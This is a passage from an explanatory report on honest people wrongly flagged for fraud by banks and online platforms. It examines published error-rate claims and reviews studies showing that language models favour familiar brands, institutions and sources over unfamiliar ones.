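The customer often learns none of this. *UK Payment Accounts*, a 2023 report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, explains that a bank commits the offence of "tipping off" if it tells customers it has reported them when doing so might prejudice an investigation. The rule makes sense for a real launderer, who would move the money on hearing of the report, but it means honest customers aren't told either. Suppose Dorota's bank reported her over eleven payments from strangers abroad in two days. She wouldn't know that those payments were the problem, so she would have no reason to send the bank the magazine article that explained them.

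### What the British figures count

British banks ended 453,230 customer relationships mainly over financial crime in 2024-25, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). That is ten times the 45,091 ended in 2016-17. Many of these customers will have been fraudsters, or people who let criminals use their accounts. The figure doesn't show how many were honest, but even if the banks were right 95% of the time, they would have wrongly cut off about 22,700 customers in one year. The FCA suggested in 2023 that the increase may reflect closer monitoring by banks, but a rise in fraud would have the same effect.

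Figures collected by Parliament's Treasury Committee show that eight banks closed more than 140,000 small-business accounts in a year, or 2.7% of the total (*New de-banking figures show more than 140,000 business accounts closed*, 2024). A few months later, the committee's *Small businesses are facing ‘needlessly tougher’ circumstances* (2024) described all of these businesses as "debanked", often with little or no notice. But many of the closures had nothing to do with suspicion. HSBC closed more than 26,000 of the accounts, and about two thirds of those were dormant or raised doubts about the customer's "financial viability", according to The Independent's *More than 140,000 businesses debanked by major lenders over past year*. Lloyds and NatWest, however, attributed the vast majority of their closures to concerns about financial crime and fraud.

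The banks also used incompatible categories to record why they closed accounts. Barclays used six categories and TSB used two. Three banks attributed 4,214 closures to "risk appetite", meaning that the customer carried more risk than the bank wanted to take on. Other banks may have closed accounts for the same reason under a different label.

Businesses seem to lose accounts more often than individuals. In the FCA's 2023 data, the middle half of firms closed 1.0% to 6.9% of their business accounts in a year, compared with 0.2% to 3.4% of personal accounts, but firms did not suspend business accounts more often. The FCA called these results preliminary because some firms counted customers while others counted accounts, and a few reported suspending or closing over 70% of personal accounts.

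Firms cited the cost of checks as a reason only for business accounts. Suppose a market stall pays its bank £150 a year in fees, but handles so much cash that the extra checks cost the bank £400 a year. The bank loses £250 a year by keeping the account, even if it is certain that the stallholder is honest. It might therefore close the account even if the fraud score is low, and a more accurate score wouldn't change that. British banks may lawfully turn customers away on these grounds, except from basic accounts for individuals.

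The FCA's follow-up report, *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024), describes unconventional customers' experiences of the checks. Charities told the regulator that banks had required every account signatory to visit a branch when the signatories changed. They also had trouble fitting roles such as treasurer into the application process. Banks had difficulty with some charities too, including one with more than 100 trustees. Adult entertainment workers reported that banks had closed their relatives' accounts as well as their own.

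Representatives of Muslim communities told the FCA they were worried that banks were more likely to reject applicants with "Muslim-sounding" names, because screening systems might flag certain words. Nobody has measured the difference in rejection rates. The evidence on migrants is just as indirect. Some banks turned away people who lacked a common form of identification, such as a utility bill showing their address, and these people probably included recent arrivals. Many banks could not tell the FCA how many customers from a particular business sector they had cut off, and several changed their recorded reasons after rechecking the files.

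Regulation Tomorrow's *Treasury Committee publishes information from FOS showing increase in debanking complaints* (2024) reports that the ombudsman upheld 36% of complaints about account closures in the latest year it covers. That rate may not hold for all closures, because customers who complain are not a random sample of those whose accounts are closed.

### Two precious-metals dealers

*Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that Bank of America suddenly closed the account of Kyle Horn's precious-metals business in San Diego with about $50,000 in it. Eighteen months later, in October 2026, Horn was suing the bank to recover the money and win protections for other customers. He says the closure almost ruined his business.

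These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and it is unclear whether software or an employee first became suspicious. If Horn's dates are right, the freeze has lasted about three times the British maximum for money held while the National Crime Agency investigates. American law forbids banks from telling customers about reports of suspicious activity, so a customer in this position may have to sue without knowing what the suspicion was.

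Another dealer, Bullion Trading, banks with Waterfall Bank but says it lost business because of JPMorgan Chase, where it had no account. It alleges that Chase repeatedly blocked or reversed legitimate transfers from Chase customers, and that Chase staff described the company to those customers as "fraudulent" or linked to scams. The company is claiming more than $500,000 in damages, according to FX News Group's *Bullion Trading takes JPMorgan Chase Bank to Court*.

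Banks have reason to be careful with such transfers, because scammers persuade people to turn their savings into gold. But if the allegations are true, Chase passed an unproven suspicion to people whose trust the dealer depended on. Before it sued, Bullion Trading had contacted Chase's executive offices and complained to regulators, and a firm that is not the bank's customer has few other options.

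### Meta's account bans in 2026

In March 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, notified Camille Hanson that it had marked her accounts for deletion. She and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of breaking its rules on fraud and deception but, as Notebookcheck's *Instagram* points out, never told her which post was the problem. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, said it would permanently delete all her information and ruled out another review. The New York Times reported her story in July, and *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises it.

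The Hansons were fairly well known, but their business depended on one company, and they had no more power over its decision than Dorota would have had.

In the same month, Meta (2026) announced that it would hand much more of its rule enforcement to advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Constantin describes this as giving AI power over appeals as well as bans, but Meta promised that people would keep "a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against account bans. That could mean that a person reads every appeal, or that people design the system and check a sample of its decisions. Some months later Meta laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done this work. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

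Several other cases in the press involve an accusation worse than fraud. For 17 years, Athenia Rodney has run JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child abuse material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees, but nothing worked until the Times intervened. A children's gym in Santa Barbara also lost its accounts, and its owner recovered them only with a local television station's help, according to ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*.

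A flag can also be factually correct and still penalize an honest business. In the Santa Monica Daily Press' *How One LA Small Business Defeated Meta's Algorithm* (2026), a man using the pseudonym David describes how he and his roommate started a company that sells stickers of people's pets. The roommate used an AI tool to fill in the forms for an advertising account. A few days later, before the business had shown a single advertisement, Meta restricted it for "automation-related activity." The partners sent in their company registration, tax letter, seller's permit and proof of real orders, but none of this disproved the accusation, because they had used automation. An employee told them that the system had detected the violation without human involvement. They got the account back after 155 days. This is one person's story, but the problem is likely to spread as more small firms let AI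 agents do their paperwork.

In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, published its first case on a banned account. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the permanent ban of an Instagram user who had threatened a journalist. The case did not concern fraud, but more than 750 people sent in comments, and most of them wrote about losing their own accounts. Many did not know why they had been banned. Some had opened a new account to pay for Meta's premium support, and Meta banned that one too, for evading the first ban.

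The Board also found that Meta can suspend a Facebook account for a limited time, but on Instagram it has no suspension between blocking a user from live broadcasting and banning them permanently. A business that depends on its Instagram page therefore risks losing it for good over an error that might have led to only a temporary suspension on Facebook.

Board member McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for entirely legitimate reasons and many inexplicably. Most are probably fake accounts that fraudsters register in bulk. But if Meta were wrong about only 1 in every 10,000 accounts it disables, it would make 100,000 mistakes for every billion. Meta does not publish its actual error rate, and the Board asked it and other platforms for detailed reports on account bans.

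### Does Meta's AI make fewer mistakes?

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told the Times that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations. He gave no error rate and no count, so his claim could be true of a very good system or a poor one. The table shows what the claim would mean for two invented teams that each penalise 1,000 accounts.

| | Correct penalties | Mistakes | Precision |
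|---|---|---|---|
| Careful staff | 910 | 90 | 91% |
| AI compared with careful staff | 1,001 | 78 | 93% |
| Careless staff | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| AI compared with careless staff | 660 | 348 | 65% |

In both cases the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes and catches 10% more violations. In the second case, about a third of the people it penalises have still done nothing wrong.

Roberts may have been comparing the number of mistakes on the same set of cases, as in the table, or the rate of mistakes per decision. If he meant the rate, Meta would make as many mistakes as before once the AI made 15% more decisions than the staff had. That could easily happen, since automation makes each decision cheaper.

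An average can also hide large differences between rules. In March, Meta said that the rate of mistakes about adult sexual solicitation had fallen by more than 60% in one test. If this result and the 13% came from the same comparison, some other rules must have improved by less than 13%, and the AI may have been worse than staff at applying them. Meta has not given a separate figure for fraud and deception, the rule it accused Hanson of breaking. It said its early tests found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, but it did not say how many honest users the same system stopped.

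Meta does publish precision for the content it removes, such as posts and comments. It was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). For the third quarter of 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90% and more than 87%, so Instagram seems to have improved. The earlier report also puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That figure covers the same mistakes as the precision figures, and it is so low mainly because Meta removes less than 1% of content.

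Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter. Together that is over 570,000 a day. In the following quarter, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls a very brief period. Few platforms publish such numbers, and Meta deserves credit for doing so. But the numbers cover content, and removing one comment is a far smaller penalty than closing a business's account.

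Roberts also said that Meta's older tools had made all five of the bans that the Times asked about. This is a fair but limited defence of the new tools, because journalists picked the five cases and some of the bans happened before the new tools were widely used. It also does not help the people who were banned. The 13% figure compares the new tools with human staff, so it does not show whether they are better than the older software that banned Hanson. Meta plans to introduce each new system only after it has consistently done better than current methods. This is sensible, but it means the older tools could go on banning people for years.

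### One flag, many services

On 28 November 2026, a developer known as Noah posted a picture of his disabled Google account, and millions of people saw it. He had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding application, which had asked him to verify his identity. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photos by using Google's AI. Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension "a mistake on our part". *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the company blamed an automated system that looks for hijacked accounts and said that Noah's use of AI had nothing to do with it.

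Google said such false positives are rare but gave no number. It also promised to let more people recover a suspended account by confirming a code sent to their phone. This would help an owner wrongly flagged as a hijacker much more than one wrongly flagged as a fraudster.

Another developer, Ed Andersen, described how a freeze on one Google service can affect others. Google froze his payments account after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his Android phone. The freeze also stopped his unrelated income from AdSense, Google's advertising network, and this in turn suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. He still had his email.

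A platform has some reason to link services this way, because a thief who controls a payments account could also redirect the advertising money. But the link makes a mistaken freeze much more harmful to an honest user. The team that checks the payment may not know or count what else the freeze has stopped, in which case it underestimates C_FP, the cost of a false positive in the threshold formula.

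### Marketplace sellers

Emma Neil bought a pair of sandals for £3 on Vinted, an app for second-hand clothes, but they did not fit. When she listed them for £2, Vinted permanently banned her for selling fake designer goods. "I did feel like a criminal," she told the BBC, according to Thred's *Vinted users complain AI is causing unfair suspensions*. Even if the sandals had been fake, Neil would have been a victim of the fraud, because she had bought them on Vinted.

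Vinted permanently banned Matthew Connor, one of the biggest professional sellers on the app, after he listed a used North Face fleece. It lifted the ban two weeks later and admitted its mistake, but by then he had lost thousands in potential sales. Connor had noticed a lot of counterfeits on the app at the start of the year and thought the company had been right to worry about them.

A website for complaints about Vinted has logged 2,609 bans and suspensions, roughly one for every 6,500 of Vinted's British users, who number about 17 million. This ratio doesn't measure the error rate, because some of the bans may have been deserved and many wrongly banned people will never have heard of the website.

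In the summer of 2026, a British Amazon seller reported that a competitor had got him suspended in under three weeks. By his account, as described by PPC Land, a few buyer accounts ordered goods, asked for refunds, left one-star ratings and then claimed that the goods were counterfeit. The seller sent his invoices, and Amazon restored the product listing within days. More orders and bad ratings followed, and three days after restoring the listing, Amazon suspended his whole selling account for the same reason. He sent the invoices again, and Amazon cleared the product a second time but left the account suspended.

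Amazon's representative on the forum offered another explanation. Invoices may show that a product is genuine, but some brands also require sellers to have written permission, and the account can stay under review until Amazon has checked this. If that happened here, the review might have come eventually without any sabotage. It is unclear from the thread which explanation is right. The representative admitted having "almost zero ability" to help with problems caused by buyers, because another team handles them. A seller under attack may therefore be presenting evidence about the buyers to a team that can't investigate them.

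Sebastian Joseph, an Amazon consultant, claims attackers know which words in a review will make Amazon hide a product automatically. He inferred this from what happened to sellers, and Amazon has not confirmed it.

### App developers, YouTube channels and musicians

Some of the 193,000 developer accounts that Apple terminated in 2025 may have belonged to honest developers. OECD's *Apple Uses AI to Block Billions in App Store Fraud*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions economic harm to legitimate developers whom the system wrongly flagged. An AI wrote the entry, which doesn't name any of these developers or give their number, so it is very weak evidence.

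The evidence on YouTube is a little better, because the company reviewed the complaints that followed the Enderman case. But a review of public complaints cannot establish the error rate for all terminated channels. Terminations for spam or scams are also particularly hard to check from outside, because YouTube removes the channel's videos, and most of the evidence is lost with them.

Musicians can be penalized for somebody else's fraud. Streaming services divide much of their royalty money according to how often people play each song, so fraudsters use bots to play songs that earn them royalties. Since 2024, Spotify has charged labels and distributors a fee for tracks with flagrant artificial streaming. A distributor can pass the fee on to the musician or take the song down. The musician may have unknowingly hired a promoter who used bots, or a stranger may have added the song to a playlist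 that bots were playing.

Suppose bots play a song 5,000 times in a month. If the song is by a beginner and has 300 real plays, 94% of its plays are artificial. If it is by a star and has 5 million real plays, the share is 0.1%. A service that penalises songs with a high share of artificial plays would therefore act only against the beginner, although the number of fake plays is the same and neither musician arranged them. The rule has some basis, since a song with almost no real listeners is more likely to be part of a fraud. But, as with a complaint rate based on ten orders, the percentage can be high simply because the total is small.

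### Shopify's 99.9%

Shopify, which provides online shops and payment processing for millions of merchants, states that it has never wrongly terminated or rejected 99.9% of the "merchants active on Shopify". Read literally, this figure counts wrongly terminated or rejected merchants only if Shopify later reinstated or accepted them, because the others would not normally be active.

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 active merchants, including 1,000 it wrongly terminated and later reinstated. It wrongly terminated another 19,000 and never reinstated them. Then 99.9% of its active merchants have never been wrongly terminated, and the figure would be 100% if the platform had reinstated nobody. Including the 19,000 in the calculation would lower the 99.9% to about 98%.

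Shopify may have meant something broader, such as all merchants active at any point in a given period. Even then, 0.1% of two million merchants would be 2,000 businesses. The percentage also doesn't measure what share of terminations were correct. If a platform with two million merchants terminated 1,000 honest ones and 1,000 fraudulent ones, half of its terminations would be wrong, even though more than 99.9% of its merchants would not have been wrongly terminated.

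Shopify also reports that wrongful terminations fell by 80% in a year, and that payout holds and reserves on legitimate merchants fell by 60%. An 80% fall could be from 5,000 to 1,000 or from 50 to 10, and part of it could come from terminating fewer merchants overall. Shopify itself decides which terminations were wrongful, so its count may leave out merchants who never persuaded it to review their cases.

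The company says that telling a fast-growing legitimate business from a deceptive one is one of the hardest problems in payments, and that it uses hundreds of signals besides the rate of disputed payments. Dorota's eleven orders in two days would test its ability to tell the difference.

### Which losses anyone has measured

Most of the large numbers in this area are counts of penalties, such as the British bank exits. Meta's figure for wrongly removed content is an estimate of errors. None of these figures measures how much money honest people lost.

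The sums come from individual claimants, and some are better supported than others. Connor's loss is fairly credible because Vinted admitted that the ban was a mistake, though "thousands" is his own estimate of sales he might have made. Horn's $50,000 is a bank balance, which a court can verify, but the damage to his business will be harder to prove. Bullion Trading's $500,000 is the amount it is seeking in a lawsuit. The pet-sticker company was shut out for 155 days before it had run its first advertisement, so it has no earlier results for comparison and nobody can calculate what it lost. A new business's limited track record makes it more likely to be wrongly flagged and also makes the damage harder to prove.

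In Germany, the regulator for online platforms received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, according to Notebookcheck. The most common complaint was that a platform had restricted an account, content or a service without properly explaining why. The official figure counts complaints, not confirmed mistakes.

### Do large accounts get better treatment?

Some platforms have separate rules for important accounts. Meta tolerated far more strikes from high-value advertisers than from small ones. Its Cross-Check programme also gives high-profile political and civic accounts an additional human review before Meta acts against them. There is a case for this, because wrongly banning a candidate during an election affects many voters. But a small business has no such protection, even if its owner depends on the account for a living.

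Fraud enforcement can also affect famous people. During Brazil's 2026 presidential election campaign, Meta enforced its fraud rules against advertising accounts linked to President Lula, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026). The Oversight Board said that specialist reviewers should have seen the case first, and asked why Meta's Cross-Check program had not covered the accounts.

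Publicity seems to help most after the penalty has been imposed. Google restored Noah's account within a day of a post that millions of people saw, after a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised to fix the problem. Rodney had help from a national newspaper, and the Santa Barbara gym had help from a television station. David and his roommate had neither for most of their 155 days. These few cases differ in more than publicity, but publicity plausibly helps because a company's press office can get a file to somebody with the power to reopen it, which an ordinary appeal often fails to do.

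The press cases cannot show whether small accounts are banned by mistake more often than large ones. Journalists are more likely to hear about an influencer with 500,000 followers than about a shop with 50, and a large account has more viewers who might report it. Large accounts could therefore be overrepresented in the news even if small accounts receive most of the mistaken bans.

Meta could answer the question with data it probably already has. To estimate precision, it must check whether a sample of its removals was correct. It could do the same for banned accounts, group them by number of followers, and compare the share of bans that were wrong in each group. It would also need the number of honest accounts in each group, because groups with equal precision can have very different false positive rates, as happened with the British benefit advances.

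## How language models treat names they do not recognise

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. A famous company appears often in that text, so the model learns what it sells and what people think of it. A one-person shop may appear a few times or not at all, and a company founded after the training data ends cannot appear. When the model is later given such a name, it can use only the file it is given and what the name sounds like.

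An honest seller with little history on a marketplace is also likely to appear rarely in the model's training data. Several experiments have found that models show familiarity bias, a preference for names from their training data over unfamiliar names with the same evidence. These experiments covered shopping, peer review and news, but not fraud checks.

### Identical products under different names

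Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three models to recommend one skincare product from a list of ten. One was from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were from invented brands that the researchers had checked none of the models recognised. All ten products had the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews, so a model that ignored names would have chosen the real brand about 10% of the time. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials.

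Chu and Hou then put one real and one invented brand side by side. The invented brand won about 5% of the time when the details were identical, and 64% of the time when its rating was just 0.1 stars higher. They estimate from these results that it would win half the time with a rating 0.075 stars higher, a 7% lower price or 1.6 times as many reviews.

Those figures are averages over three models that behaved differently. With the 0.1-star advantage, the invented brand won 92% of trials with OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude chose the invented brand at most 42.5% of the time, even with the largest rating advantage in the experiment. But when the invented brand's details were clearly better all round, the real brand won only about 3% of trials across the three models.

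Chu and Hou conclude that the brand name acts as a tiebreaker. In a further experiment, product details explained 82% of the variation in rankings and the brand only 1.2%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied quality, and the brand had a large effect among products of medium quality, where a real brand ranked 1.5 out of ten on average and an invented one 5.6. This effect is a problem for fraud work because platforms mostly give language models the cases that cheaper tools have left unclear.

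Fabricated evidence could also lead the models to favour an unfamiliar brand. When the researchers added a made-up clinical trial to the invented brand's description, the models chose it over the real one 73% of the time. In lists of ten where some invented brands' descriptions included such claims, the models never recommended an invented brand with a plain description. If fraud reviews worked the same way, an unknown fraudster with fake credentials would pass more easily than an unknown honest seller without impressive credentials.

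### The same web page under an invented brand

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, tested newer models on real product pages. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked five pages from best to worst for each of 24 Italian shopping questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. The researchers changed only the brand, product name and web address in the text of one of the pages.

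The page ranked 3.21 on average under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one. That is equivalent to dropping one place in 44 of every 100 rankings. The real brand ranked higher with all four models and in all four sectors.

| Change to the page | Places gained |
|---|---|
| Real brand and product instead of invented ones | 0.44 |
| A less known real brand instead of an invented one | 0.19 |
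| A better known real brand instead of a less known one | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Rewritten text instead of the original | 0.02 (not significant) |

Having a name the models recognised helped, but greater fame made no clear difference. The "less known" brands had all appeared in the models' own earlier answers. The experiment did not include any real but obscure businesses like Dorota's, which probably fall somewhere between those brands and invented ones.

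The five pages described different products, so the name affected the ranking even when pages were not exactly tied. But the researchers deliberately picked a page that had ranked near the middle beforehand, where Chu and Hou also found the largest effect. A page that was clearly the best or worst of the five might have moved less.

The rewrites changed only how the facts were presented, for instance by putting the decisive information first. They barely helped, whereas a better rating or a lower price helped a lot in Chu and Hou's experiment. If fraud reviews work the same way, Dorota would gain little from polishing her appeal letter and more from adding another repair invoice.

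### Does more fame help?

Popularity bias is a preference for more popular names over less popular ones, even when the model recognises both. Monaco and colleagues looked for it by putting 80 shopping questions to three AI search services and collecting 19,200 answers. The services mentioned or cited brands in the most popular fifth between 1.4 and 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Some of those brands may have been better, so the page experiment is stronger evidence of bias.

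Letting the models search the web did not reduce the effect. A brand that people looked up ten times as often on Google appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 with search turned off, and 0.89 more with it turned on. One possible reason is that the models put familiar names into their searches. For travel questions, GPT-5.5's first search contained 45% of the most popular brands it went on to mention, but only 7% of the least popular. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) also found that ChatGPT adds familiar brands to its searches, and that it names some brands without a page to support them.

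A model checking a seller for fraud could search for the seller's name, but it might find very little about someone who sells two accordions a month.

In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) found much less popularity bias. They asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to name up to five brands in each of five product categories. Across 1,200 lists, a brand's prominence among consumers, by a standard measure, had little to do with how often the models recommended it. The models never suggested Braun or Philips for a coffee maker and almost never suggested Disney for a cruise.

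The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Monaco and colleagues measured popularity by Google searches, and Malthouse and colleagues found that search interest was the best predictor of recommendations. Malthouse and colleagues tested only real brands, most of them established, so their results provide little evidence about names that are new to a model.

Both studies also required the models to come up with names themselves, and the names they produce depend heavily on how the request is worded. Craftsman drills never appeared when the request was simply for a cordless drill. They appeared in 35% of lists when the request described a particular customer's needs, and in 81% when it used language from Craftsman's marketing. A fraud check supplies the name, so the experiments with fixed products and pages are a better guide to how a model might behave in one.

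### Prestige in peer review

In peer review, a model judges one paper at a time, much as a fraud reviewer judges one account. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini assess ten published scientific papers under invented authors' names. They randomly assigned each author to Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious universities in the same states. The data are from December 2024 to February 2025, and the model is now old.

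An affiliation with a less prestigious university lowered a paper's quality score by about 1% when the model acted as an editor and 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer. It also raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely statistically significant difference. These effects are small, but the papers were all good enough for a leading journal, and Howell and colleagues expect a larger effect on borderline papers, where a small change in score is more likely to alter the decision.

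In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) took 252 submissions to a machine-learning conference, including rejected papers, and attributed each to eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities in turn. All nine models favoured the highly ranked group, but most comparisons ended in a tie. For the rejected papers, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to the highly ranked university in 15.6% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 6.9%.

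The researchers also calculated a finer score from the probabilities a model assigned to each possible rating. With the small open model Ministral 8B, the ordinary rating favoured highly ranked universities in 4.3% of comparisons of accepted papers and lower-ranked ones in 1.5%. With the finer score, these shares rose to 68.6% and 26.6%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call the increase for highly ranked universities a hidden bias, but the ratio between the two groups hardly changed. The finer score mostly broke ties, and some of the differences it picked up may be tiny. In a fraud system that uses such scores, these differences would matter mainly for cases near the threshold.

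The models' written comments show that a modest affiliation can count for or against an author. In one review, Google's Gemini noted the University of Lagos as a minor concern because the authors might lack resources. In other reviews, models gave authors from lesser-known institutions the benefit of the doubt.

Prestige is also not quite the same as familiarity. All four universities' names very probably appeared in GPT-4o-mini's training data, and the model may have rated two of them lower because of what it had learned about them. In Dorota's case, the problem would be that the model had learned nothing about her.

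### Which sources models believe

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, come closer to the fraud question because they asked for a yes-or-no judgement. They showed seven open models screenshots of news articles, changed the newspaper's name at the top, and asked whether the source was credible and trustworthy. The scores from their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, imply that its probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" was more than 99% for *The New York Times* and about 1% for the *National Enquirer*. For a generic name, it was about 68% with a serious-looking layout and 50% with a tabloid one.

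The model therefore treated an unfamiliar newspaper as uncertain rather than untrustworthy, which is some evidence that unfamiliar names do not automatically look suspicious. But it scored the *Daily Mail* higher than either generic newspaper, even though a professional rating service gives the *Daily Mail* a low credibility rating.

For the same model, the newspaper's name had about 1.8 times as much influence on credibility ratings as the quality of the article's sourcing. The model rated a badly sourced article from a trusted newspaper as credible and a well-sourced article from a distrusted one as not credible. When asked, it could identify which articles cited proper sources, so it had detected the difference in sourcing but given it less weight than the name. In two of the seven models, sourcing mattered more than the name.

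A language model can favour another source over a small actor even when it recognises neither name. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims attributed to invented sources. Most of the models favoured claims from government agencies and newspapers over those from private individuals and social media users. All of them tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

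Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences. Organised hostile reports could therefore work on a language model too.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) provide something like a false positive rate in *Decoding AI Judgment*. They gave three older models the text of news websites' homepages and compared the models' verdicts with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Of the sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, GPT-4o-mini called 33% unreliable. This may be partly because a homepage often doesn't show what NewsGuard checks, such as how a site handles corrections. The study did not compare famous sites with obscure ones, but two of the models listed "local news" among their reasons for trusting a site, so being small is not always a disadvantage.

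### From unfamiliar to suspicious

These experiments measured recommendations, quality scores and trust in information, but none asked a model whether somebody had committed fraud. Ranking is an especially poor substitute for that question because something always has to come last. A model that favours familiar names can produce the same ranking as one that treats unfamiliar names as suspect, but only the second would be likely to accuse an unknown seller.

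Chu and Hou argue that their models' preference for known brands was not simply distrust of unknown names, since a small advantage was enough to overcome it. They also point out that the strength of the preference depended on the known brand. With a rating 0.1 stars higher, an invented brand of battery beat Duracell 67% of the time, but an invented brand of cable beat Anker only 43% of the time. Their argument is reasonable for shopping but weaker for fraud, where the instructions tell the model to look for deception and an unfamiliar name might seem more relevant.

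A model should treat an unfamiliar name as almost no evidence of fraud, even if it is right to trust familiar ones. Suppose it recognises the names of 5% of honest sellers and 1% of fraudulent ones. Recognising a name then divides the odds of fraud by five, but not recognising it multiplies the odds by only 99 ÷ 95, or 1.04. If 0.5% of sellers are fraudulent, an unrecognised name raises the probability of fraud from 0.50% to 0.52%.

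Some models may treat an unfamiliar name as a reason for suspicion. *Adaptive Linguistic Prompting (ALP) Enhances Phishing Webpage Detection* (Bhargude, Gonehal and colleagues, 2025) prints GPT-4o's assessment of the website of 12voltdoesit, a car-electronics business. GPT-4o wrote that the address "does not correspond to a widely recognized brand" and that the amateurish design might indicate phishing. It still classified the site as harmless, with a confidence of 6.5 out of 10. This is one answer from an older model.

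People can also build suspicion of unfamiliar names into a system. Bhargude and colleagues gave the model a worked example in which a scholarship website is "highly suspicious" because its address uses generic words unrelated to any well-known institution. They also told the model to label a link as phishing if it was unsure and the link seemed suspicious. This improved accuracy on a test set that was about half phishing, but in ordinary traffic most doubtful links could belong to honest people.

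A system can also exempt well-known names from suspicion. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) describes a system that treats links to the 10,000 most popular websites as likely safe before the model judges a message. This is a sensible way to save work, and it doesn't label the remaining sites dangerous. But any mistaken suspicion about a link will then fall on less popular sites, including those of nearly every small business.

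The harm from a familiarity bias would depend on its size. Dorota's marketplace acts on scores above 80, and hers was 82. If three of those points came from her unfamiliar name, she would otherwise have scored 79 and kept her listings. A bias of that size would affect only sellers already close to the threshold. If an unfamiliar name added 30 points, the system would penalise sellers with quite ordinary records.

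An institution could measure this with the method Monaco and colleagues used for product pages. It would take closed cases in which it had established the truth, run each one several times with a famous, an obscure and an invented name, and compare the fraud scores. It should use current models, since OpenAI has already replaced GPT-5.5, its newest model in the controlled experiments, with GPT-6. The most important measure is how many honest sellers cross the threshold only because of the name.

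### Hiding the name

The obvious remedy is to remove the name before giving the file to the model. Howell and colleagues recommend this for peer review, and note that it is easier to enforce with a model than with people, because the model has only the text it is given.

A simpler alternative is to tell the model to ignore the name, but the evidence is mixed. Liao and Cao found that telling their main model to judge only the article's evidence reduced the gap between trusted and distrusted newspapers by 89%. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), which tested models' preferences between sources more broadly, found that simple instructions were often not enough.

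Removing a name doesn't always hide the identity. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers in Howell and colleagues' study after the names were removed, and the researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent this. Models in the Italian study guessed the brand behind an anonymous page 38% of the time when asked, though they might not have tried otherwise. Such leaks mainly benefit famous actors, because a model may recognise a well-known brand from its product description and go on favouring it, but it won't recognise Dorota from hers.

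A missing name can also count against people. All 13 models in the study by Schuster and colleagues preferred information from a named source to information marked "No source available". GPT-4o-mini recommended rejecting anonymous papers more often than papers with a named author, even one from a less prestigious university. An institution that hides names should therefore hide them for everyone, use a neutral label such as "Seller A" instead of a blank, and set its threshold using files anonymised this way.

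The harder problem is that identity is often the evidence in fraud work. A login page with Apple's logo at an address that doesn't belong to Apple is suspicious because the two names don't match, and a system that hid both names would miss it. It would also miss a banned seller who returns under a new name, or a bank account in somebody else's name.

The institution can often hide the names from the model and still compare them. Ordinary software or a member of staff could check Dorota's documents and tell the model that the account holder and the owner of the bank account have different surnames, and that a marriage certificate connects them.

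Withholding the name works only when somebody has already collected the evidence. A model without Dorota's name can't look her up and find the magazine article that explains her burst of orders. A separate search would have to find the article first and pass on its contents with her name removed.

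## How accurate language models are at detecting scams and fraud

Researchers have measured how often language models mistake legitimate websites, emails and conversations for fraud. The false positive rates range from under 1% to 60%, depending on the model, the evidence it was given and the legitimate cases the researchers chose.

### False positive rates in direct tests

*How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (Ji and Kim, 2025) tested models on the web addresses, screenshots and page code of 19,131 phishing sites and 243 legitimate ones, and allowed them to answer "uncertain". *ScamFerret* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) let the model gather more evidence by opening more pages, searching the web and social media, and looking up who had registered the web address.

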